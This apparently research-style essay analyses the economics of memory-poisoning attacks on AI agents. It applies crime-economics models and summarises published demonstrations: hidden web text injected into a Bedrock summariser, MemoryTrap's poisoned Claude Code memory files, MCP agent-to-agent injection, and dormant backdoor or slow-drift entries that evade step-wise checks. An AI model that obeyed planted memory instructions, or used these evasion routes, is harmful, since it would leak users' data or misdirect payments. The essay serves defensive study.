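Many organisations run the same agent software, so a method that works on one may work on others. Schechter and Smith studied this situation for ordinary software in 2003. Their serial thief finds an unreported flaw in a widely used product and robs one victim after another until somebody discovers the flaw and the manufacturer repairs it. If each theft earns v on average, after allowing for failures and expected fines, and each use of the method has a probability d of exposing it, then the method is worth

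v + (1 − d)v + (1 − d)²v + … = v/d.

If each theft yields $10,000 (v) and has a 5% chance of being the last (d), the thief can expect 20 thefts and the method is worth $200,000. Doubling d to 10% halves that value to $100,000. At 5%, a thief could profitably spend $150,000 developing a method to use against organisations with only $10,000 each to steal, because the thief recovers the cost from all the victims together. Schechter and Smith concluded that an organisation has to judge its security against what the thief could earn from every user of the product.

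The same reasoning should apply to AI agents when an attack that works on one also works on others. The MemGhost emails worked on several agent products in tests, which suggests that an attacker can develop an attack once and use it against many victims.

A serial thief may do better by starting with a poorer victim if that robbery is less likely to expose the method. Schechter and Smith compare the two orders in which a thief could rob two targets. If robbing one doesn't change the risk at the other, the thief should start with the target that has the higher v/d, where v is the value of the loot and d is the chance that the robbery exposes the method. Suppose a bank's agent would yield $50,000 with a 50% chance of exposure, and a small shop's agent $5,000 with a 1% chance. The ratio is $100,000 for the bank and $500,000 for the shop, so the thief robs the shop first. With enough similar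 shops, the thief might never reach the bank, because somebody would discover the method first. The calculation leaves out the thief's time. Robbing a hundred shops takes longer than robbing one bank, so an impatient thief may prefer the bank.

In Schechter and Smith's model, a parallel thief attacks all its victims at once, before a repair can spread. The thief can't adapt the attack to each victim and has to recognise the loot automatically, and many simultaneous break-ins are easier to notice. Each extra victim adds a small probability r that the thief loses everything. If r and the loot are the same for all victims, the thief's profit is highest at about 1/(2r) victims, or 5,000 when r is one in 10,000. The model implies that even an automated attacker has reason to limit the number of victims and avoid targets that add unusual risk.

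Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, looked at how quickly mass attackers take up new methods. Their model attacker pays a large fixed cost to build an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) and then earns money from it at a rate that declines as users install repairs. The attacker puts off building another one as long as

C/(rN) > [δ/(λ + δ)] × Δθ,

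where C is the cost of the new exploit, rN the most it could bring in, λ the rate at which users repair their systems, δ the attacker's discount rate and Δθ the extra share of systems that the new exploit would open up. If the old exploit already reaches most of the same machines, Δθ is close to zero and the new one isn't worth building.

They tested this on about two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec had collected from its customers' computers. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Mass attackers also tended to use a single exploit for each version of a program and to choose flaws that were easy to exploit. The one clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was largely a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no work to write.

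Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Perhaps few people have the skill to write exploits, although the competitive underground market for exploits makes that less likely. The data also cover ordinary software from more than a decade ago, and the model leaves out attackers who pursue particular high-value victims. Still, the result gives a reason to expect that mass attackers will be slow to adopt memory poisoning while phishing and stolen passwords continue to work. The Internet Explorer case suggests the delay could end quickly if someone published a tool that others could copy.

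They found that an exploit that gives more control over each machine earns more per victim, so the attacker needs fewer victims to recover the development cost. For the same reason, an agent that can approve payments would presumably attract attackers more than one that only answers questions.

### Ransomware and large victims

Ransomware gangs encrypt an organisation's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. Some spend weeks attacking one large company in the hope of a ransom in the millions, a practice the security industry calls big-game hunting. Such attacks seem to contradict the idea that most crime has to rely on cheap methods that work against many targets.

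*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a group of ten people who make 200 attacks a year, succeed in 6.4% of them and collect an average of $165,000 from each success. The expected revenue is about $10,560 per attempt, or roughly $8,450 after the group pays about 20% of each ransom to the operator who supplies the ransomware. A gang with these results would lose money if it spent $20,000 on every attempt. At the same success rate, it would need a ransom of about $390,000 to cover that cost and the operator's share, and only fairly large organisations are likely to pay that much.

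Attacks on large organisations are consistent with Herley's account. Attackers can see a company's size in its published financial reports, and larger companies can pay more, while the work of breaking in may increase much less. Ransomware also has some features of a mass attack, because gangs rent the same software from a shared operator and the threat works on almost any organisation that needs its files. A gang can try many organisations with little effort and save the laborious work for those that prove both vulnerable and rich.

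In the same model, each successful attack causes an estimated $800,000 of harm, almost five times the average ransom. These figures are the modellers' estimates, not a real gang's records, but the modellers compared their results with actual payments. Scaled up to all such groups, the estimates imply about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million. That total doesn't separate out payments from large organisations, so it can't be used to measure how strongly gangs prefer them.

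Ransomware turns part of the victim's loss into the attacker's gain, because the victim will pay to limit the damage. The attacker doesn't need to find another buyer for the encrypted files, since the victim values them most. Sabotaging an agent's memory could in principle earn money in the same way. But the attacker would have to prove that the memory was poisoned without revealing enough for the owner to repair it, and the owner could often restore an earlier copy.

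Criminals may make more from misdirected payments than from ransoms. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment sent to the wrong account. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) cites an FBI figure of $2.77 billion in reported losses from such fraud in 2024, more than three times Chainalysis's total for ransoms. The two figures measure different things, since the FBI counts reported losses, some of which may have been recovered. But most of the money lost to this fraud goes straight to the thief, so it is a closer model than ransomware for an attack on an agent that pays invoices.

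### What language models change

Herley's distinction depends on human labour being expensive. If software could study each victim and write a suitable attack, an attacker could tailor attacks and still send them to everyone. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would make this possible. They start from a simple formula:

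value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack.

Traditional attackers choose between reaching many victims and making a large profit from each. Language models could increase the profit per victim without reducing the number of victims, and make it worthwhile to attack software with only a few hundred users.

The researchers had a language model search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords. It found more than 600, twice as many as a conventional search tool, and made fewer mistakes. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model $60 to $100, so the extra expense paid off if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. A more capable model read each employee's correspondence and identified one who was having an affair, which an extortionist could use. Running that model over the whole collection would have cost several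 thousand dollars.

Other tests came out worse for the attacker. In one, a model searched a million images from the web for private financial information, at about one cent per image. This led the researchers to 12 genuine cases, at a cost of more than $800 per case. In another, a model examined 200 little-used browser extensions for $270 and reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Carlini and colleagues had to check these reports by hand and judged the attack unprofitable at that price.

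The test closest to an attack on an agent involved a bank's website. The researchers assumed that an attacker could already run code in the customer's browser, and had a model direct that code to wire $500. The model completed 11 clicks and seven text entries for $3. At that price, the attacker would break even with a success rate of 0.6%, excluding the cost of getting into the browser. The test mainly shows that automating the clicks has become cheap. The theft itself would be harder, because the real bank would have asked for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient.

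Models can now do some of the work that people still had to do in 2025. Carlini and colleagues could not get a model to produce and verify working exploits for the browser extensions. *Mako* (2026) describes a system that does this for websites, at a total cost of $478.99 for 104 test targets, or about $4.61 each. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, reports that the cost of attacking already known flaws had fallen to a few dollars even with GPT-4. These prices cover only model use, not the work of building the system. A real attacker would also pay for attempts on sites where the system can find no flaw, whereas every test target is built to contain one.

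Suppose, in the invented example, that a model cuts C, the cost of preparing the tailored attack, from $20,000 to $200. The break-even success rate for the $500,000 agent then drops from 4% to 0.04%. If the success rate stays at 4%, an agent that controls just $5,000 becomes worth attacking. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same condition from the defender's side, ignoring punishment: attacks become unprofitable once the probability of blocking them exceeds 1 − C/G. For the $500,000 agent, the required blocking rate would rise from 96% to 99.96%.

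When attacks take less work to tailor, attackers have a reason to pursue less valuable targets as well as rich ones. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) expects this to affect small and medium-sized firms, which could receive convincing, individually written messages even if they aren't valuable enough for a person to spend time on. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that agents will examine each compromised system and extract the most value from it while still attacking many others. Both are forecasts, and the evidence of criminal use shows more modest changes. OpenAI's misuse reports, cited in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, found that attackers often added AI to their existing methods without gaining fundamentally new abilities.

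Whether attackers would still prefer high-value agents depends on what remains scarce. If attempts cost almost nothing and don't interfere with one another, the attacker can try every agent with a positive expected gain. But cashing out may still require accomplices and accounts that the police haven't frozen. Someone who can launder only ten payments a month would want the ten largest they can get away with. The attack method may also be scarce, because every use risks exposing it. In that case, attackers would again rank targets by v/d, as in Schechter and Smith.

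For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues probably underestimate how much an unreliable model hurts an attacker. A clumsy attempt that leads a defender to the method could also lose the attacker all the later victims. They argue that if 10% of attempts fail because the model invents a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value, which holds for failures that nobody notices.

Some of the fall in costs is already visible in memory poisoning, where models wrote both the MemGhost emails and the optimised payloads in MemoryDojo. Neither experiment included finding out which agents control money or getting the proceeds out, so neither measured these two important costs of a real attack.

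### Attackers who don't want money

Becker counted an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", so his model can include people who act from anger, loyalty or curiosity. Allodi and colleagues likewise allow the revenue in their model to take the form of admiration on hacker forums. The formula still works if G stands for whatever the attacker values, but then any attack can be explained afterwards by assuming that the attacker valued it enough. The formula makes useful predictions only if there is independent evidence of what the attacker wants.

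A saboteur can benefit from the victim's loss alone. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists benefit from damage whether or not they take anything, and that they probably feel they have less to lose if caught. A competitor can also profit from a rival's losses without stealing from it. Such attackers may want to falsify a hospital record even if a thief would earn nothing from it. They therefore probably choose targets by how much harm an agent could do, which may lead them to very different agents than choosing by how much money an agent controls.

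Spies want information, so they may value an agent that handles no money but reads a minister's correspondence. States can spend far more on a target than a criminal could recover from it. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models would make little difference to states, which already had the people and money for sophisticated attacks. The newer results on cheap exploits weaken that judgment somewhat, since even a state has a limited number of skilled staff. A state also has reason to save its best methods for important targets, because using them risks exposing them.

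Predictions about these attackers are much less certain than predictions about thieves. In an earlier version of their model, Allodi and Massacci (2015) left out targeted attackers because nobody can know their motives and targets in advance and there is little data to test a model against. In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley disputes the assumption that every possible weakness will attract an attacker, but only for financially motivated crime against the general public. He accepts the assumption for high-assurance settings, where a single determined adversary may be enough. An agent in a defence ministry belongs in that category, and so might a hospital's agent during a war, even if no thief would find it worth attacking.

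## What persistence adds to an attacker's gain

The case for expecting attackers to take more interest in high-value agents, meaning those whose delegated authority could earn an attacker a large gain, has four premises:

1. Attackers choose their attacks by expected net gain.
2. A successful action by a high-value agent earns the attacker more than one by an ordinary agent.
3. Persistent memory multiplies that gain, because the agent can repeat the action in later sessions.
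4. The attacker's costs and risks do not rise enough to cancel the increase.

If all four hold, a high-value agent with persistent memory is a more attractive target than the same agent without it. Attackers won't necessarily prefer such agents to every other target, because persistence also multiplies the gain from attacking ordinary agents.

The premise about net gain fits thieves better than spies or saboteurs. A high-value agent's worth depends on what it controls, and the attacker's costs depend heavily on the agent's defences. Existing experiments allow at least a rough estimate of the effect of persistence.

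### Counting the later sessions

*Bad Memory* (2026) compares memory poisoning with cross-site scripting, an older attack in which an attacker's code runs in the browser of someone visiting a website. Ordinary prompt injection resembles the reflected form of this attack, in which the code arrives with a particular request, usually through a link that the victim clicks. Memory poisoning resembles the stored form, in which the code stays on the website and runs for everyone who opens the page.

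The attacker's expected gain from one planting is

expected gain = g × (p₁ + n × p₂),

where g is the gain from one successful action and p₁ is the chance that the agent carries out the action in the session in which it reads the hostile text. The number of later sessions before someone removes the entry is n, and p₂ is the later-session success rate. This expression takes the place of s × G in the general formula for net gain, so the attacker still has to subtract costs and the expected penalty. It also assumes that the agent reads the hostile text in the first place.

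The MemoryDojo experiments by Yang and colleagues measured both rates. With Mem0 and a filled memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 12.90% of the sessions in which it read the hostile text and in 2.58% of later sessions. The first session thus gives the attacker 0.129 expected successes, and five later sessions add as many (5 × 0.0258 = 0.129). Fifty later sessions add 1.29, ten times as many, if the rate stays constant. At $1,000 per success, the first session is worth $129 to the attacker and all 51 are worth $1,419.

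The same calculation gives very different results for the other memory systems.

| Memory system, filled | First session | Each later session | Later sessions needed to match the first | Gain from 50 later sessions, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.06% | 4.66% | 2 | 29 times |
| Graphiti | 3.23% | 1.54% | 3 | 24 times |
| Letta | 10.48% | 0% | never | none |
| Mem0 | 12.90% | 2.58% | 5 | 10 times |
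| Memora | 20.16% | 5.32% | 4 | 13 times |

On Letta, persistence added nothing. The agent retrieved the hostile entry in about 8% of later sessions but never acted on it.

Fifty later sessions is an extrapolation for most of these runs. Only one of the 31 trajectories is that long, and the average has about 21 sessions after the planting. The Mem0 percentages correspond to 16 successes in the planting sessions and 67 in the later ones, so the later sessions in these runs yielded about four times as much as the first. The 67 successes came from only 27 of the 124 runs, an average of two or three each, so an attacker with these results would get nothing later from most victims. This unevenness matters to someone who has spent weeks preparing an attack on one agent, but hardly at all to someone attacking thousands.

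Persistence is worth more to an attacker who can test the wording beforehand. When Yang and colleagues used optimised payloads in a single domain, starting with an empty memory, all five systems obeyed more often in later sessions than in the first. On A-MEM, the rate was 44% in later sessions and 19% in the first, so each later session was worth more than twice as much as the first. The gain also depends on the model. With the same payloads on Graphiti, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed immediately in 51% of runs but in only 0.28% of later sessions. An attacker would need about 180 later sessions to match the first, so nearly all the value of attacking that agent comes from the first session.

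Other experiments suggest that the Mem0 example may understate the success rate in later sessions. *Hidden in Memory*, a study of planted entries that lie dormant between conversations, found that assistants that had retrieved the false memory took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of evaluations. The figure for Mem0 with a filled memory was 13%. If it had been 60%, with retrieval unchanged, the success rate in later sessions would have been about 12%, and the attacker's gain from those sessions would have matched the gain from the first almost immediately.

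However, some demonstrations of persistence depend on conditions that real agents may not meet. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) points out that an earlier attack called Zombie Agents works only if the agent stores the same hostile text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

A larger gain matters most for attacks that would otherwise fall just short of being profitable. If an attack costs $500 to prepare, an agent that yields $129 in one session isn't worth attacking, but it becomes worth attacking if it yields $1,419 over 51 sessions. For an agent with a hundredth of that value, the gain rises from $1.29 to $14.19, and the attack remains unprofitable. Persistence increases both gains by the same factor but makes only the more valuable agent a target. If the attack costs almost nothing to send, both agents are worth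 attacking even without persistence, which then mainly increases the proceeds.

### Time to discovery

The simple formula treats all later sessions alike. A fuller version allows them to differ:

expected gain = g(0) × p₁ + Σ L(t) × g(t) × p₂(t).

L(t) is the chance that the entry is still in memory at the t-th session after the attacker plants it. In that session, g(t) is the gain and p₂(t) is the success rate.

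L(t) depends on the time to discovery, the number of sessions before someone finds and removes the entry. If the chance of removal between one session and the next is always h, the expected number of later sessions is

(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = (1 − h)/h.

A 2% chance gives an expected 49 later sessions, close to the 50 in the Mem0 example, and a 10% chance gives nine. Above one in six, the attacker can expect fewer than five later sessions, which on the Mem0 figures would add less than the first session yielded.

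In practice, a successful theft makes discovery more likely, because a supplier who hasn't been paid will complain. If half of all successful thefts lead to the removal of the memory entry, the attacker will succeed at most twice on average, however long the agent runs. An entry that copies documents to an outsider may last much longer, because nobody goes unpaid. But the attacker keeps gaining only if new documents arrive, since a second copy of the same customer list is worth nothing.

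The same number of sessions can also span different lengths of time. An agent that checks an inbox every half hour runs 50 sessions in about a day, while one that its owner opens once a week takes almost a year to run as many. A monthly inspection of memory would come too late for the first agent, but would find the entry in the second after about four sessions.

In the Calgary study of how such delays might arise, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Karimipour's colleague explains in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation that they checked whether each attack succeeded and also followed the agent's behaviour over time. The researchers named four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

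Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Backdoor triggers, which activate on a particular cue, and slow drift, which changes the agent's behaviour gradually, could escape evaluations that examined one step at a time. Other attacks followed what the researchers call a non-monotonic pattern, in which the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack took effect. A security team that checked during the quieter stage might conclude the problem had gone away.

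These delays help the attacker avoid discovery, but the attacker gains nothing from an entry while it is dormant. Waiting increases the total gain only if it lets the entry remain in memory for sessions it would not otherwise have reached, or act in more valuable ones. The article doesn't give a typical length for the delays, so it doesn't supply a value for n. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access and notes that a constructed set of simulated attacks cannot show how common such attacks are in reality.

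Checking entries when the agent writes them may not shorten the time to discovery much. A different paper also called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that filters at this stage let through records that look harmless. Some of these become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together with other records, or when a later query contains a trigger.

### Fading, sharing and growing authority

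The tenfold figure for Mem0 also depends on p₂ staying constant, but Mem0's rate declined over time in MemoryDojo's mixed-domain runs. If the 2.58% rate shrank by a hypothetical 5% of its value after each session, 50 later sessions would yield about 3.7 times as much as the first, and adding more sessions could never raise the total above four times. Even a slow decline can therefore remove most of the gain from persisting over many sessions.

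Retrieval doesn't have to decline over time if the planted entry is in a file that the agent loads every session, as with MemGhost. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the entry falsely stated that the daily sending limit on the user's Zelle payment account had risen to $10,000. That entry could be in the agent's context every day without affecting anything until the user asks about a large transfer, so constant retrieval doesn't guarantee a constant success rate.

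If several people share a memory, n includes all their sessions. If 20 employees each use the same workplace agent once a day, an entry planted through one of them could influence 50 sessions by the middle of the third day, well before a weekly check. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, warns that a poisoned entry can also pass to subagents, to which an agent delegates part of its work.

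Sharing memory among users doesn't multiply the attacker's gain by the number of users. A false instruction about invoices is irrelevant to most colleagues' requests, so the average success rate will probably fall. Each additional user might also notice a strange answer. The attacker benefits most if another user has authority that the original victim lacked, such as permission to approve payments.

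An agent's own authority can grow as well. A company might first let an agent read invoices, then let it pay small ones, and raise the limit after a few months without mistakes. At the same Mem0 rates, if a success is worth $100 in the planting session and the next 25 sessions, and $1,000 in the 25 after that, the expected gain is about $722, compared with $142 if the agent's authority had stayed the same. About nine-tenths of the $722 comes from the last 25 sessions.

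This possibility gives attackers a reason to poison agents that aren't yet worth robbing. New agents may also be easier to poison, since entries planted halfway through a run were less effective on most of MemoryDojo's memory systems. An attacker could plant an entry while a company is testing an agent and benefit once the company trusts the agent with more money. The company might even extend that trust because the agent behaved normally for weeks while the entry lay dormant. Starting the live system with an empty memory removes this advantage. No published experiment has tested an attack that spans the move from trial to live use.

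### When one theft is enough

A thief who can get an agent to transfer $500,000 today has little reason to plant a memory entry for next month. Ordinary prompt injection is enough if the agent can already make the payment and the hostile text reaches it at the right time. Waiting gives the owner a chance to find the entry or tighten the payment limits. Such a large theft would almost certainly prompt an investigation, so the attacker couldn't count on a second success.

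The relevant measure for this thief is the chance of at least one success, because the thief gains only from the first. On Mem0 with a filled memory, the attack worked in the planting session in 12.90% of runs and at least once afterwards in 21.77%. Some runs may belong to both groups, so the chance of at least one success over the whole run was between 22% and 35%. Persistence therefore made a single theft roughly 1.7 to 2.7 times as likely, which is useful to the thief but far less than the tenfold increase for someone who can collect repeatedly. On Letta, persistence made no difference to the chance of a single theft.

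Persistent memory also lets an attacker plant an entry months before the payment it targets. Some agents may handle a $500,000 invoice only once or twice a year. Without persistent memory, the attacker has to get the hostile text into that particular session, which requires luck or inside knowledge of the company's schedule. How much persistence helps depends on whether the entry survives until the invoice comes and whether the agent then retrieves it. Experiments so far have covered at most 60 sessions.

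Given this objection, persistence is less valuable to a thief, but it is still useful unless the first attempt is very likely to succeed. In that case, a single-session attack gets the thief nearly everything a persistent one would and leaves fewer traces to remove.

### The evidence a stored entry leaves

An attack that uses a planted memory entry can leave evidence in an agent's logs. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that use a visible memory tool to look up where to send information. A successful attack on these agents has to call the memory tool before the email tool, and investigators can search the logs for that sequence. The method depends on retrieval being logged as a separate step. An agent that loads its memory automatically at the start of a session would presumably log no such call.

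Persistence can also make an attack harder to investigate. The text of a one-off instruction is normally in the log of the session in which the agent obeyed it, according to slides from an OWASP conference (2026), whereas a poisoned entry can sit unnoticed among memories that the agent trusts. An investigator who opens the log of a fraudulent payment may see only what looks like the user's standing preference. The email that created the preference could have arrived weeks earlier, in a session that nobody has reason to examine. Habler calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "trust laundering" and considers it extremely hard to trace.

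Even with the complete memory available, finding the responsible entry can take a lot of work. *DriftGuard* (2026) discusses a method that repeats the task once for each retrieved memory, leaving that memory out to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Mem0 could return up to 20 results per session in the MemoryDojo tests, so investigating one suspicious session could take 20 reruns. An owner also has to suspect something first, and according to The Hacker News, few users ever open the files where their agents keep memories.

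The remaining evidence may deter an attacker, depending on what it reveals. The memory entry alone seldom identifies who wrote it, although a bank account or email address it mentions might. For a thief in a country where conviction is unlikely, being identified is less of a danger than someone working out the method, because the software's developers could then block it for all users.

Schechter and Smith's formula for a serial thief, v/d, can be used to weigh that danger against the larger gain. It divides the average yield per victim, v, by the chance of exposing the method, d. On the Mem0 figures, staying for 50 later sessions multiplies v by 11. If a quick theft has a 1% chance of exposing the method, staying is better only if the chance of exposure over the whole period is below 11%. A thief with one good method and many possible victims may therefore do better to steal once from each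 and leave nothing in memory.

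## What control of an enterprise agent's memory is worth

The examples so far used invented sums of money. What a real attacker could earn from a company's agent depends on what the company lets the agent read and do. The number of companies with such agents also matters, because an attacker who develops a method for one will want to reuse it on others.

### How widely companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said theirs was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. "Scaling" is the stage after experiments and pilots. These are shares of respondents,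 so the shares of companies may differ.

Agents are much less common in any one department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the same survey, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

Many companies also limit what their agents do alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in deployment. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), summarizing that work, reports that 68% of production agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Ten steps may still be enough to change a supplier's bank details. In a Deloitte survey, only 15% of respondents had several agents working together at scale, and many of those used them for low-risk tasks with low returns.

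Some products allow agents to act without supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents, 13 of them enterprise platforms. Eight of the 13 connect to customer databases and can update records. Agents built on six of the platforms can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish it without human involvement. An outsider's email could therefore start the session that plants an entry in the agent's memory.

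There appears to be no published figure for how many enterprise agents have persistent memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) calls whether and how to provide it a central design question for every production agent, so evidently some developers leave it out. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy study of commercial assistants, started with nine products that had long-term memory, but Meta AI and Perplexity dropped the feature during the study. McKinsey's 40% is a poor guide to how many large companies have an agent whose memory an attacker could poison, because some agents in full use may have no memory and some pilots may have it.

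### What an attacker could gain

A planted memory entry is worth nothing to an attacker unless the agent can do something with it. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says developers can give an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service tools it may call, document collections, memory and the ability to run code. Developers choose each of these separately, so two agents with identical memory systems can differ greatly in value to an attacker.

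An attacker can use an agent that reads contracts, customer lists or board papers to steal confidential data, then sell it, threaten to publish it or trade shares on it. The agent needs permission to read the documents and a way to send them out. Permission to open web pages can be enough to send them, because the agent can put the data in the address of a page it requests from the attacker's server. A company that has blocked its agent from sending email may therefore overestimate how well it has protected its documents. But most internal documents have no obvious buyer, and the attacker may have to search through many to find one that does.

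Credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another, are easier to use. The attacker can log in with them or sell them to someone who will. An agent can leak credentials only if it has access to the files or settings that contain them, as coding and IT agents often do. A planted memory entry could make the agent keep collecting new keys after the company replaces the old ones. The entry can instead make the agent give advice that leads employees to store their keys carelessly. The agent then doesn't need access to the keys, but the attacker needs access to wherever employees put them.

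An attacker can make money more directly by manipulating purchasing and approval decisions. A fraudster might plant a false supplier, a false approval procedure or a false statement that a supplier has changed banks. The agent can act on this without a person only if it has permission to edit supplier records or approve changes. If it only makes recommendations, the fraud also has to get past the person who decides. A genuine supplier could also profit from a planted preference, and marketers try to manipulate assistants' memories for the same reason. But the supplier would earn only its margin, which is $10,000 on a $100,000 order at 10%, while a fraudster who delivers nothing could keep most of the $100,000.

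Smaller decisions also depend on memory. *When Does Memory Help?* gives the examples of a customer's ID and a previously agreed refund amount, which an agent must remember to make the right tool call. If the amount in memory were false, the agent could issue the wrong refund. In a pilot test, however, agents that had the correct fact in context failed to act on it 45 to 53% of the time, so they would presumably often fail to act on a false one too.

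Stolen source code has few buyers, though it may help an attacker find weaknesses. An attacker could gain more by getting a coding agent to add a weakness to software that the company sells, then using it to attack the company's customers. The agent needs permission to change the code, and the change has to pass review and testing. The attacker must also wait for the release, which suits a patient attacker, such as a state, better than a thief who wants money quickly. One developer's poisoned files can also affect colleagues if the team shares them. Check Point Research notes that developers who copy a project automatically get its Claude Code settings, and that anyone who can contribute to the project can change those settings.

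Finally, an agent may be valuable to an attacker for the other systems it can reach. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin exploited such connections. One agent passed on hostile text as an ordinary task, and the next agent trusted it because it came from inside the organisation. In some cases, this led a server to send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. Google has fixed a related flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, while a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 was rated only 2.7.

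Mohiuddin's attacks passed instructions between agents without needing persistent memory. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* describes an April 2026 Unit 42 finding that the starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore platform created permissions that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. An attacker who controlled the least protected agent could therefore target the most valuable one. Amazon replied that nobody should use these automatically created permissions in production. The number of companies that do so anyway is unknown.

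### Three demonstrations

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) shows how an outsider could get data from an agent through its memory. The researchers built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents that could book and cancel trips and read web pages, with a separate memory for each user. They kept Amazon's default instructions for summarising sessions but left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional protection against prompt injection, switched off.

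The attacker in this scenario has no access to the system and persuades a user to give the chatbot a link. The linked page contains hidden text that imitates the markers enclosing the conversation in the summarising prompt. At the end of the session, the summarising model treated part of this text as its own instructions and copied the attacker's request into memory. The user saw only an ordinary answer about national parks, because the hidden text targeted the summary, not the reply. In a later session, the chatbot booked a flight the user requested and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by putting them in a web address.

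Unit 42's test was a single working example with no success rate. It showed that a web page could make the chatbot leak data in a later session if a user supplied the link and the protections were off. Unit 42 infers that agents with other tools could also take unauthorised actions, but it didn't test any. The stolen flight details would be worth little to most thieves, and the attack affected only one user because each user's memory was separate. It could still last a long time, since developers can set Bedrock to keep memory for up to 365 days.

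Amazon recommended turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 accepts that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack and doesn't consider it a flaw in the platform. The fix was a change of settings, not a patch, so each company that builds an agent decides whether to apply it.

In Cisco's 2026 demonstration against Claude Code, known as MemoryTrap, the attacker started from a much stronger position. A user asked the agent to set up a project from an untrusted source and approved installing its software packages. During installation, a hostile script ran with the user's permissions. It overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer, changed the agent's global settings and ensured that memory would be on whenever the user started the agent.

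Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into its system prompt. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent did so every time. In a second example, they asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, a kind of password for programs. It recommended a source file that would become part of the project's shared code, advised against safer methods and gave no warning.

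Cisco infers that an agent with poisoned memory could put secrets into production code, weaken security throughout a codebase and spread bad practices to colleagues, but the demonstration showed only bad advice to one user. Habler warned in Help Net Security that the poisoning could spread to other users and subagents, while Cisco's own account shows it persisting only across projects, sessions and restarts on one computer. Some of that persistence came from changed settings that added the attacker's text to every prompt, so the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The script also edited the memory files directly, which makes the attack closer to a break-in than to poisoning an agent through an email or web page.

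Anthropic stopped putting user memories in Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. According to Cisco, this greatly reduces the memory files' ability to override the agent's core instructions. Anthropic also said it deliberately lets programs running as the user edit settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a scenario about a travel assistant, which Faizan describes in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. While searching for travel advice, the assistant opens an attacker's page and stores hidden text naming a fake emergency booking service. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake service. The attacker would presumably profit by charging for bookings or collecting payment details.

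Nobody tested this on a real assistant. Faizan supplies a short program that finds certain phrases in a web page, saves them and repeats them in answer to a question. It contains no language model, so it can't show whether a model would store the false service or recommend it later. Faizan calls the example a concept, not a full attack scenario. Press coverage was less consistent about whether the attack had been demonstrated. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a threat model, while IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported research showing that memory poisoning can dupe agents.

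Forcepoint proposes to fix this by giving each memory a risk score and blocking or questioning those that score highly. In the sample program, an entry that the user hasn't confirmed gets 25 points, and a word such as "vendor" or "support" adds another 25. The program blocks anything with 50 points or more, so it blocks the fake booking service, but it would also block an unconfirmed note about a genuine vendor. That would be a serious problem for a purchasing agent.

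### Two agents in the same company

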